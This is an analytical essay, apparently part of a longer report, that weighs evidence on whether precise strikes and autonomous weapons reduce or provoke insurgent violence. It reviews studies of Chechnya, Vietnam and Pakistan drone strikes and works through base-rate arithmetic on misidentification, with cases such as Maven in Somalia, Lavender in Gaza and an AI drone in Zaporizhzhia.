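If Lyall is right about reputation, whether people notice an autonomous weapon matters as much as whom it hits. Drones that circle a village all day might act as a permanent show of force. If a small drone goes unseen until it kills a man on an empty road, the insurgents might have less need to respond, because fewer people would know they had been hit. The army could reduce the response by striking less often or less conspicuously, but better target recognition would not reduce it.

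This argument explains why existing fighters attack more, but not why Vietnamese villagers formed guerrilla squads or why local governments could no longer collect taxes. Those effects may depend much more on whether the bombs killed the wrong people.

### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall's earlier study, published in 2009, is the main quantitative evidence that indiscriminate fire can reduce attacks. It covered Chechnya, where Russian forces were fighting separatist insurgents, and compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it had not, before and after the shelling.

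The design depends on the shelling being close to random. As Dell and Querubin summarise the argument, the gunners were often drunk and had a policy of firing at random intervals. If so, whether a village was shelled would have had little to do with whether insurgents were about to become more active there.

Lyall found that attacks fell by 24 per cent in shelled villages relative to villages that were not shelled. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks either. These findings seriously challenge the idea that killing civilians always creates more insurgents than it deters. Kocher and colleagues, who reached the opposite result in Vietnam, call the study extremely careful.

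The shelling was random, but that does not establish why attacks fell. The shelling may have driven people away. An empty village has no young men to recruit and nobody to bring food to a hideout, so attacks could fall without anyone changing sides. A Russian commander might not mind, but the people who left took their grievances with them, and the insurgents may have recruited some of them elsewhere.

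The insurgents may also have moved. Suppose a shelled village and its comparison village would each have had ten attacks. If the fighters move one attack from the first to the second, the shelled village will have nine and the other eleven, a difference of 18 per cent, although the total has not changed. In a study that measures the difference between villages, this will look like a success unless the researchers also check where the fighters went.

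Counting attacks also leaves out the people the shells killed. If shelling a village kills three residents and prevents one ambush that would have killed two soldiers, attacks fall but more people die. Some commanders would accept that exchange, but any claim that the shelling reduced violence should still include the deaths it caused.

The result also does not support using autonomous weapons in particular. If random shelling works, it does so without identifying anyone, so an army that wanted to copy it would not need software that distinguishes fighters from civilians.

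### Why the results might differ

The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. A village may see little violence because the insurgents have lost it, or because they control it so completely that they don't need violence there. Kocher and colleagues give this as a possible reason their results differ from those for Chechnya. Similarly, Taliban attacks could have risen because the group was growing or because it was trying to hide its weakness. Guerrilla squads and tax collection are better measures of who is winning a village, but researchers have good data on them only for Vietnam.

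The insurgents also differed. Shelling a whole village can turn its residents against insurgents only if the residents can do something about them. Chechen groups were local and loosely organised, so an uncle or a village elder might have been able to tell the fighters to go elsewhere. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam. American aircraft dropped leaflets with a picture of a ruined village and the words "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Other leaflets contained advice to ask the Viet Cong to leave, but no explanation of how unarmed farmers could persuade them.

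The idea that bombing backfires while shelling works is a less promising explanation. Dell and Querubin's measure includes artillery fire as well as air strikes, and American gunners in Vietnam also fired at regular intervals without a specific target.

Whether civilians stayed or fled could matter more. In Vietnam, most people seem to have stayed in or near their bombed hamlets, often because they were too poor to leave, so the Viet Cong could still recruit them. If shelling emptied Chechen villages, the results from Vietnam and Chechnya would be consistent, and neither would show that people who stay in a bombed village become more obedient.

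None of these explanations has been properly tested, because each war is a single case and the wars differ in all these ways at once. The evidence from Vietnam is the strongest on whether bombing can drive local people into an insurgency, while the evidence from Afghanistan is better on whether attacks depend on civilian deaths. An army with more accurate autonomous weapons might therefore make fewer enemies among villagers and still face more attacks in the months after each strike. American drones in Pakistan used much more precise weapons than the bombers over Vietnam, so their strikes are a closer match for such an army.

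## What drone strikes did to violence in Pakistan

The CIA carried out just over 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. These remotely piloted strikes are the closest precedent for precise killing by autonomous weapons. Because the United States had no troops fighting on the ground there, studying these strikes avoids a problem with Lyall's study of Afghanistan, where soldiers near the target might have attracted the later attacks.

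Studies of drone strikes in Pakistan reach opposite conclusions. One finds that the campaign roughly halved insurgent attacks where the drones flew, while another finds that every strike led to more terrorism across the country.

Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, describe how the drone campaign grew and then slowed. The first strike killed a Taliban leader, Nek Muhammad, in June 2004. The CIA carried out nine strikes from 2005 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 122 in 2010 and ten in 2015. Nearly all the strikes hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) on the Afghan border, and about 70 per cent hit one district there, North Waziristan.

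At first the CIA mostly targeted named people. From 2008 it also carried out "signature strikes", which *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) describes as strikes on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without specific intelligence about who they were. An autonomous weapon looking for fighters would have to make a similar judgement.

Nobody knows how often that judgement was wrong. New America, a Washington think tank, counts about one in ten of the dead as civilians, or nearly one in five if everyone of unknown status was a civilian. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, cites an estimate of 32 per cent for the years to 2010 and gives reasons to distrust all such figures. US officials tended to assume that any dead man of military age was a militant, armed groups often sealed off strike sites, and Pakistani media published high counts without checking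 them.

### Fewer attacks where the drones flew

In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Johnston and Sarbahi studied what happened in and around the tribal areas after individual strikes. They found a fall in terrorist incidents, which Saeed and Spagat put at about 5 percentage points. This shows that the strikes caused the fall only if the exact week of a strike is close to random. Johnston and Sarbahi defend that assumption by arguing that chance factors such as the weather affect when strikes happen.

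Violence may fall after a drone strike for reasons unrelated to the strike. Mahmood and Jetter give the example of a group choosing a new leader. Its members travel to meetings, which makes them easier to find, and they carry out fewer attacks while they reorganise. A strike during that period would appear to have reduced violence even if it had no effect. Strikes could also wrongly appear to increase violence, because the CIA might strike when it expects an attack, and Pakistani intelligence sometimes gave it the names of militants who had already attacked inside Pakistan.

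In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) studied the programme as a whole by comparing parts of the tribal areas where American drones could fly with parts where they could not, before and during the programme. In the year before it began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

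The strikes did not kill enough people to explain so large a fall in violence. Mir and Moore attribute much of the fall to fear of detection, and Saeed and Spagat report that Mir and Moore put that share at three-quarters. Militants who thought a drone might be watching moved around less, used their phones less and trusted each other less. Rigterink cites related research in which leaders stopped holding meetings and lost contact with their men for months.

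Strikes can reduce insurgents' capacity in this way with few deaths. This effect supports the case for force separately from the claim that strikes frighten people out of helping insurgents (3b), because the people it frightens are already fighters. Like the deterrent against joining an insurgency, it would weaken if drones struck farmers almost as often as fighters, because hiding would then protect a fighter less.

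As with the shelled villages in Chechnya, fighters may have moved to the places used for comparison, which would exaggerate the difference. If a fighter went to Karachi instead, the comparison would leave out his attacks there.

In their 2018 article, *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?*, Jaeger and Siddique studied January 2007 to September 2011 and found that strikes affected Taliban and al-Qaida violence more in Pakistan than in Afghanistan. Saeed and Spagat read the article as evidence of retaliation within a week of a strike. But in an earlier version, Jaeger and Siddique found that Taliban violence in Pakistan fell after strikes that failed to kill a leader. They interpreted this as deterrence, and found little or no sign that killing leaders made the Taliban less able to attack.

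### Wind as an accident

Mahmood and Jetter used wind as an instrumental variable for drone strikes. An empty Predator drone weighs 4,900 pounds, a quarter as much as an F-16, and a typical drone cannot operate in crosswinds above 15 knots, according to an American tactical guide. Gusts at Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, exceeded 15 knots on 989 of the 4,018 days from 2006 to 2016.

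They first measured how much wind reduced strikes. In the 2019 version of the study, a 10 km/h increase in wind gusts was associated with 0.021 fewer strikes that day, about a fifth of the daily average of 0.10. They then used the wind to predict the number of strikes on each day. Militants do not control the wind, so the predictions do not reflect any CIA decisions to time strikes in response to militants. Finally, they related the predicted strikes to the average daily number of terror attacks across Pakistan over the following week.

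With a single instrument, the whole procedure comes down to one division:

effect of a strike = change in later attacks ÷ change in strikes = −0.092 ÷ −0.021 ≈ 4.4

Both changes are for a 10 km/h increase in gust speed, and the −0.092 is calculated from the other two numbers. Each strike therefore led to 4.4 more attacks a day. An ordinary regression on the same data found no effect. Mahmood and Jetter attribute this to the CIA striking when militants were likely to attack less anyway.

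*Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) attributes up to 19 per cent of terror attacks in the period, and more than 3,000 deaths, to the 420 drone strikes.

The main danger is that wind might reduce attacks directly, for instance by emptying the market a bomber meant to attack. Mahmood and Jetter found no significant link between wind and attacks on the same day. But they estimated 0.05 fewer attacks when gusts were 10 km/h stronger, more than half the 0.092 they attribute to strikes, and the margin of error allows for a larger effect. If windy weather lasts several days, the wind itself could explain part of the fall in attacks the following week. A trend common to Pakistan and Afghanistan is unlikely to explain the result, because strikes in Pakistan did not predict attacks in Afghanistan.

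Taken literally, the estimates are also far too large. At 4.4 attacks a day for seven days, each strike would lead to about 31 attacks, and 420 strikes would lead to about 12,900, more than the 11,461 Pakistan had in the whole period. The 2019 version attributes 16 per cent of attacks to strikes by multiplying 4.4 by the average of 0.10 strikes a day, then dividing by the average of 2.85 attacks a day. This counts only one day's strikes, although strikes on each of the previous seven days would add to a day's attacks. The published estimate is lower, at 2.9 attacks a day, but each strike would still lead to about 20 attacks, and strikes would account for three-quarters of all the terrorism in the country, not 19 per cent.

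The effect also did not fade in the 2019 version, where Mahmood and Jetter found it was about as large up to 60 days after a strike. That would mean one strike led to more than 200 attacks. Retaliation should die down eventually, so a constant effect suggests that the wind was a proxy for something that changed slowly, over months or years.

### Calm years and windy years

Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reran the published analysis and reproduced every table and figure. The estimated effect stayed positive and statistically significant when they used different software, let an automatic procedure choose the control variables, or removed the controls altogether. But removing the controls raised the estimate from 2.9 attacks a day to 7.5, and using average wind speed instead of gusts as the instrument raised it from 3.4 to 21.

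Then they added year fixed effects to compare each day only with other days in the same year. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly wind predicts drone strikes, fell from 19.4 to 1.1. Researchers usually want at least ten. Within a year, windy days did not reliably have fewer strikes than calm ones, and in 2013 and 2014 they tended to have more.

Most of the original result therefore came from comparing years. Less windy years had more strikes, but the campaign peaked in 2010 because of decisions in Washington, not the wind. A year with many strikes can differ from others in ways that also affect terrorism, such as an election or a split in the Taliban. Mahmood and Jetter controlled for a steady trend over time, but that cannot account for a campaign that rose and then fell.

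With year fixed effects, the estimate is 3.7 fewer attacks a day, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 fewer to 6 more. We therefore can't use wind to tell whether the strikes increased or reduced attacks, and the result does not show that they were harmless. Mahmood and Jetter used the same instrument to find that strikes led to more anti-American protests, angrier newspaper articles and more Google searches for "jihad", so those findings have the same problem.

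### Clouds, rain and a closed airbase

Saeed and Spagat tried several instruments and decided that cloud and rain worked better than wind. Cloud interferes with both the camera an operator uses to watch the target and the laser that guides the missile. Saeed and Spagat also used the closure of Shamsi, an airbase in south-western Pakistan from which the CIA flew drones. Pakistan closed the base because NATO forces had accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border checkpoint in November 2011.

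One study counted only suicide bombings in Pakistan, week by week, from July 2008 to the end of 2016. It estimated that each drone strike led to about 0.4 more suicide bombings across the country in the same week and about 1.6 more within four weeks. It attributed 27 to 33 per cent of all suicide bombings in the period to drone strikes.

This study has the same problem with totals. It covers about 300 strikes and 400 suicide bombings. At 1.6 bombings per strike, the strikes would have caused about 470 bombings, which is more than the total. The figure of 27 to 33 per cent fits only the smaller estimate for the same week. Mahmood and Jetter, who used wind, had found no significant rise in suicide bombings within two months, and suggested that preparing a bomber might take longer. The two studies that use weather therefore reach different results on suicide bombings, which Saeed and Spagat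 consider the most typical type of attack by the groups the CIA was targeting.

Most of the instruments' power comes from the airbase closure rather than the weather. In a test of whether each one added anything useful, the statistic was 29 for the closure and 6 for cloud and rain. The closure variable is 0 until 26 November 2011 and 1 afterwards, so it compares the periods before and after that date. Anything else that made the later period more peaceful would look like a result of closing the base. Two possible examples are Osama bin Laden's death in May 2011 and the White House's requirement, from 2013, of near-certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Saeed and Spagat control for three Pakistani offensives and for the years 2011 to 2013, which removes some of these influences but probably not all.

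If the extra bombings were real, most happened far from the strikes, with over four-fifths more than 100 kilometres from North Waziristan. Saeed and Spagat found almost none beyond 400 kilometres, a radius that includes Islamabad. A study limited to the tribal areas would miss most of this reaction.

### Killing leaders, and missing them

Rigterink used a different source of chance, whether a strike aimed at a leader killed him. Strikes failed because the leader had just left, had not yet arrived, or was only wounded. Rigterink reviewed reports of 443 strikes, which described 137 of them as attempts on a leader. Only 45 of those were aimed at people whom Stanford University's independent profiles of militant groups also list as leaders, and 15 of the 45 killed their targets.

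After a hit, the leader's group carried out more attacks than groups did after a miss. The difference was significant in three of the next six months, when attacks were 48 to 70 per cent higher. Groups averaged seven attacks a month after a miss, so the increase in those three months was roughly three to five attacks a month.

Rigterink's explanation is that leaders often want less violence than their fighters do, because they have learned that killing civilians loses the group support. A new leader has less authority and more reason to hide, so fighters do as they like. After a strike killed their leader, groups attacked more civilians, left more attacks unclaimed and fought more among themselves, and the increase was larger in groups that had relied on central control. But they also claimed more attacks and attacked more military targets, which looks more like an organisation showing that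 it can still fight, or taking revenge, than one that has lost control of its fighters.

The result is based on only fifteen hits, and it depends on which groups count as al-Qaida. Rigterink includes the branches in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa, which carried out nearly all of al-Qaida's attacks. The effect disappears if one counts only the core organisation and its branch in the Indian subcontinent. Rigterink argues that leaders in the tribal areas at least tried to control the distant branches, but concedes that readers who reject this may have to conclude that killing leaders made no difference.

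If misses reduce violence, comparing hits with misses could also show a rise even when hits have no effect. A drop after misses would fit Jaeger and Siddique's finding about strikes that killed no leader. In Rigterink's main analysis, misses had no detectable effect. But when Rigterink followed groups for 15 months, attacks were significantly lower than usual in the third month after a miss, the same month that hits and misses differed most in the main analysis.

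Of the strikes in these studies, the misses most resemble the mistaken strikes that matter here, because they often killed people but removed no leader. Misses killed an average of 4.6 to 7.5 civilians each, compared with 0.9 to 2.4 for hits, though the gap could be due to chance and a few very deadly strikes may account for much of it. If civilian deaths drove the response, attacks should have risen more after misses than after hits. Rigterink also tested this directly and found no evidence that strikes that killed civilians led to more attacks, either by the targeted group or by militant groups in general.

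This is evidence against the idea that each mistaken death brings a surge of recruits, but it is not decisive. With 30 misses, a modest increase would be hard to detect, and the civilian counts are unreliable. None of the other studies described here separates strikes that killed civilians from those that did not. Mahmood and Jetter explain that reports of who died were often missing or inconsistent.

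Survey evidence has not settled the matter either. In a 2018 survey by Shah, which Saeed and Spagat describe, 71 per cent of respondents from North Waziristan said that strikes did not create new militants, and 8 per cent said that they did. But the sample included many tribal elders, lawyers and students, groups that the Taliban often targeted. And even if strikes created only a few militants, those few could have done great harm, because the average suicide bombing killed about 13 people.

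### Local calm and attacks elsewhere

| Study | What it counts | Where | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Terrorist incidents | Tribal areas and nearby | Week by week | Down about 5 percentage points |
| Mir and Moore | Insurgent attacks | Area where drones flew | Whole programme | 9 to 13 fewer a month |
| Jaeger and Siddique | Taliban and al-Qaida violence | Pakistan and Afghanistan | Days after a strike | Retaliation in Pakistan, but less violence when no leader died (earlier version) |
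| Mahmood and Jetter | Terror attacks | All Pakistan | One week | 2.9 more a day per strike, but no clear effect within years |
| Saeed and Spagat | Suicide bombings | All Pakistan | One to four weeks | 0.4 to 1.6 more per strike |
| Rigterink | Attacks by the leader's group | Worldwide | Six months | Up 48 to 70 per cent in three months, comparing hits with misses |

Some of these results are compatible, because Mir and Moore compare having drones overhead with not having them, while the weather studies estimate the effect of one more strike. Militants in North Waziristan who feared surveillance would have stayed off the phone on cloudy days too, so day-to-day changes in the weather can't be used to measure the effect of living under surveillance for years. The drones could have reduced violence in the district even if each strike provoked a bombing in Peshawar.

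The net effect would then depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. The CIA carried out about ten strikes a month in 2010. If the programme was preventing 9 to 13 attacks a month in the area under the drones, provoking only about one attack elsewhere per strike would have cancelled the gain. Saeed and Spagat's estimates are above or below that figure, depending on the time window.

The evidence for a local fall in attacks is stronger than the evidence for a nationwide rise. The evidence for the fall rests on a comparison between places as well as over time, and the fear of detection that Mir and Moore describe fits what other researchers have learned about how militants behaved. Several independent sources give some support for a nationwide rise, but each depends on an assumption that looks doubtful. It is reasonable to believe that strikes provoked some retaliation, but the estimates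 of 19 and 33 per cent are too unreliable to quote as measurements of it.

For an army considering autonomous weapons, how much of the drones' effect came from watching and how much from striking may matter more than the total effect. If most of the benefit came from militants' fear of being seen, drones that watched constantly and struck rarely might keep much of it and provoke less retaliation. A person could still approve every strike.

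Any retaliation fell mostly on Pakistanis. Just over half of all terror attacks in the period were on government targets, including soldiers and police. Saeed and Spagat quote the case of a man who filled his car with explosives and drove it into a Pakistani army convoy after a drone killed his mother, two sisters and seven-year-old brother. The CIA had no convoys in Pakistan to attack, so it could continue the campaign at little risk to its own people. The fourth position describes this situation, in which local allies bear the consequences of a strike (4b).

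## How often an autonomous weapon would strike the wrong person

An autonomous weapon might have to make the kind of judgement the CIA made in its signature strikes in Pakistan, but about far more people. If nearly all of them are civilians, a weapon that rarely misclassifies anyone can still aim a large share of its strikes at civilians.

### Why a small error rate can mean many mistakes

Suppose a weapon assesses 100,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are combatants. It detects 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly classes 1 per cent of the civilians as combatants. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 combatants and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. If it attacks everyone it flags, 52 per cent of its strikes are mistaken, even though it classifies 99 per cent of civilians correctly.

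Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent cuts the number of civilians flagged to 99, or about 10 per cent of strikes. Changing the population the weapon scans has an even larger effect. If half of the 100,000 people are combatants, a weapon with the original 1 per cent false-positive rate flags 45,000 combatants and 500 civilians, so about 1 per cent of its strikes are mistaken.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Mistaken-strike share |
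|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 10% |
| 50% | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

In symbols, where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of combatants the weapon detects, and *f* is the false-positive rate:

mistaken-strike share = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

An honestly run test can therefore still understate how often the weapon would strike the wrong person. If a manufacturer tried the weapon on photographs, half of them of combatants, about one in every 90 targets it chose would be a mistake. In a district where one person in a hundred is a combatant, the same weapon, working equally well, would be wrong about more than half of its targets.

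An army can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. If an informer correctly reports that four of the eight men in a farmhouse are insurgents, half the people the weapon assesses there are combatants. The informer has already ruled out most of the area's civilians before the software assesses anyone. Without such a tip, a weapon patrolling over a market would have to rely on its software to tell fighters from civilians, and the same software would make more mistakes there.

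The false-positive rate also depends on how often the weapon scans the population. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of misclassifying each civilian as a combatant, and each day's errors are independent. After 30 days it will have flagged about 2,900 of the 99,000 civilians, but at most 1,000 combatants, the total number present. A weapon that circles a district for a month therefore needs a much lower error rate per scan than one that flies over once.

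A second look before firing can reveal a mistake. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be burying a bomb. The crew had time to move to another angle, and from there they saw that the diggers were children.

If a weapon with a 1 per cent false-positive rate had to classify a person as a combatant from two angles before flagging them, and its errors were independent, it would flag about ten civilians instead of 990. It would also find only 810 combatants instead of 900, which many commanders would think worthwhile. But a second look would not correct every error. If half of the 990 civilians were carrying tools that looked like rifles from every angle, the weapon would still flag about 500 civilians.

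### What people get wrong

The fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is with soldiers and pilots, who also misidentify people. Analysts at CNA have studied more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from two decades of military operations. They found that about half of the incidents in Afghanistan involved misidentification. Other wars may differ, and CNA has not published a share for the whole collection.

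The figure is also a share of the harm, whereas the mistaken-strike share is a share of all strikes. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes, harms civilians in 20 and misidentifies the target in 10 of those, misidentification accounts for half of its harmful strikes but 1 per cent of all its strikes.

Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, a civilian's appearance or behaviour makes them look like a threat. In a misassociation, the army has correct information about a fighter but attaches it to the wrong person. For example, a drone crew may follow an insurgent's car, lose it behind some buildings, and start following a different car on the other side.

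CNA (2018) describes a case of misperception in Kunar province in May 2011, when soldiers mistook girls for armed men. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers' observation post every day for a week, at least once from near the ridge where the girls were working. The girls had taken off their headscarves to carry grass in them, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. The soldiers killed one girl and wounded four, all between 6 and 17 years old.

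The soldiers were in effect assuming a high base rate, which was reasonable after a week of attacks but made weak evidence look strong. Software that based its assumptions on recent attacks could make the same mistake, even though fear and fatigue don't affect it.

Better recognition alone would not have prevented another mistaken strike. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone in Uruzgan province watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, believing they were carrying fighters towards American troops. Analysts studying the video elsewhere told the crew that there were children in the group, but the crew did not tell the troops. The troops called in helicopters, and the attack killed or wounded 23 civilians. An autonomous weapon would not have needed to relay the warning, but it would have had to spot the children itself and give their presence enough weight.

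Some civilians behave as an attacker would. At checkpoints, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Some drivers thought green meant go, kept driving, and came under fire. A perfect sensor would have recorded what the soldiers saw, a car that kept driving after a warning. Rumble strips and clear signs would have helped more than better sensors.

CNA (2024) sorts the causes of civilian harm into four groups: failures of communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, bias and false assumptions, and failure to look for ways to reduce the harm. Machines might well do better than people at avoiding bias and false assumptions. Understanding the civilian environment is harder, because a weapon without information about the local harvest could misidentify girls carrying sickles on a hillside as fighters.

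### Errors that AI might catch

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm and concludes that AI could at least partly address all of them. This conclusion is an informed judgement, and CNA did not test any such tools in combat.

Software could prevent some misassociations by warning the crew that the car on the screen is not the one they were following earlier. It could also look for a red cross or red crescent on a roof. Operators often miss these symbols because they are concentrating on a threat, or because infrared cameras do not show colours clearly.

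CNA's other two leading suggestions concern collateral damage. Software could raise an alarm when someone walks into the target area just before a strike, which drone operators can easily miss because they tend to zoom in during the last moments of an attack. It could also raise an alarm when new vehicles have appeared beside a building since planners estimated who was inside.

All four tools warn people who are about to strike. If such a tool mistakes a water tank for a group of children, the army may lose a chance to kill a fighter, but an autonomous weapon that mistakes a group of children for fighters may kill them. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in a warning system and disastrous in a weapon. An army could also get most of these tools' benefits while a person still approved every attack, so the benefits support using AI in targeting more than they support autonomous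 weapons.

### Recognition in bad conditions

Armies publish little about how well their software recognises targets in snow, in dust or under camouflage. The best-known figures are for Project Maven, the American computer-vision programme. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

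Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in an American airborne corps identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to around 30 per cent. Computer vision has improved quickly, so current models are almost certainly better than the first ones, but these results show that a system may not work as well in a new place as it did where its makers trained it.

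None of these figures is a false-positive rate. A detector that finds only 30 per cent of tanks may never mistake a tractor for one. But missing more targets raises the mistaken-strike share, even if the false-positive rate stays the same. In the first worked example, if dust cut detection from 90 to 30 per cent and the weapon still misclassified 1 per cent of civilians, it would flag 300 combatants and 990 civilians. The mistaken-strike share would rise from 52 to 77 per cent, although the weapon would hit no more civilians than before.

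The error rate depends just as much on the kind of target. Lewis and Ilachinski mention a Chinese system with a reported accuracy of 92 per cent at tasks such as identifying American military aircraft on runways. Few things on a runway look like a military aircraft except other aircraft. But an insurgent who has put down his rifle looks like any other man in the village, even through a better camera.

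Jamming does little to a camera, but it can cut the radio link through which a person would approve an attack. That vulnerability is a large part of the case for autonomy. Jamming can also send a weapon off course, so that it searches among people its planners never meant it to assess, where the base rate may be lower. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies without a link behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to find out afterwards what it saw or attacked. The army would then have no record from which to calculate the weapon's error rate.

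Even correct detection can lead to a mistaken strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. One survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said he was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

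If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person made the mistake of treating it as hostile. A test of how well Maven found vehicles would have counted the detection as a success.

### The Lavender list

The most widely quoted error rate for an AI targeting system comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the resulting list of suspected militants had about 37,000 names. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10 per cent were wrong.

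The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

As Abraham describes it, Lavender's 10 per cent error figure is the share of people on its list who did not belong there, which is close to the share of strikes that would hit the wrong person. People often misread it as the share of all civilians the system misjudged. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were listed wrongly. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so the false-positive rate would have been around 0.17 per cent. A system can classify more than 99.8 per cent of civilians correctly and still list thousands of them as targets.

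The real figure for civilians could be higher, because the army reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter. The officers said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold. With a lower threshold, the list would include more fighters and also more civilians. An army could therefore double a system's mistakes by lowering the threshold, without changing its software.

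Lavender's reported errors also had patterns. The system sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of militants, and it sometimes flagged people who had acquired a phone that once belonged to a militant. If a system flags one civil defence worker because of their calls, it will probably flag a colleague for the same reason.

As described, this was AI-assisted targeting, because an officer approved each strike. But some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check would catch a wrongly listed woman but miss nearly all wrongly listed men. If the accounts are accurate, human approval would have made little difference to the error rate.

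### Somalia before and after Maven

American forces in Somalia have fought al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, with drones and special forces for more than a decade. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the same investigation that Airwars published, says they began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, though people still approved the strikes. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

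| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

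The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this rise could easily be due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear roughly one time in four.

The figures also cannot show what Maven contributed. The United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could by itself have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. If it helped with only 20 of the 153 strikes, the comparison provides almost no evidence about its effect.

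Maven could have increased civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes, without making any identification less accurate. One of its purposes was to find targets faster, and the rise in strikes is consistent with that. This would be a real example of the earlier hypothetical, in which an army with more accurate weapons killed more people by mistake because it struck more often. But an army that had just relaxed its rules would also have struck more often without the software.

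The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, gives 91 to 167 likely civilian deaths for the whole campaign. The lower figure is below the 104 deaths in these four years alone, so presumably the two counts were based on different criteria or Airwars later revised its assessments. The page lists only five deaths confirmed by the United States.

The investigation found no evidence that AI made American targeting in Somalia more accurate. Palantir, which makes the main Maven software, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The figures do not support that claim, but they are too weak to refute it, because the looser rules could have masked a modest improvement in accuracy.

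Data from the years before Maven also give a crude estimate of how often people strike the wrong target. If one strike in seven harmed civilians, and misidentification caused about half of those cases, as it did in Afghanistan, about 7 per cent of strikes were mistaken. This estimate applies the share from Afghanistan to a rate from another war, and it leaves out unreported harm.

To match the human figure of 7 per cent in a district where 1 per cent of people are combatants, a weapon that detected 90 per cent of the combatants could misclassify only about 0.07 per cent of civilians, or about one in 1,400. If scouts or informers narrowed the search until half the people assessed were combatants, the weapon could misclassify nearly 7 per cent of civilians and still match the human figure. American crews in Somalia had usually narrowed the search before they fired, so a claim that a machine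 is more accurate than a person means little unless both start with the same information.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides almost no information about error rates. The victims were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone was one of a group of about six.

The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. It had no antenna, and Meduza reports that none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. The small computer inside was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they found terrain images on it that the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

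The account still comes mostly from one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its own. Nvidia sells these modules for robots, so its confirmation does not show what the Russians used them for.

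According to Ukrainian officials and specialists cited by The Insider, the drone selected its own target near the end of its flight, and its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It exploded before reaching that target, so the deaths are not evidence of how well the software selected it.

Better recognition might not have saved anyone either. A drone that correctly identified a propane tank and blew it up could have killed everyone filling their cars. A program that detects tanks does not check who is standing beside them unless its makers add that check.

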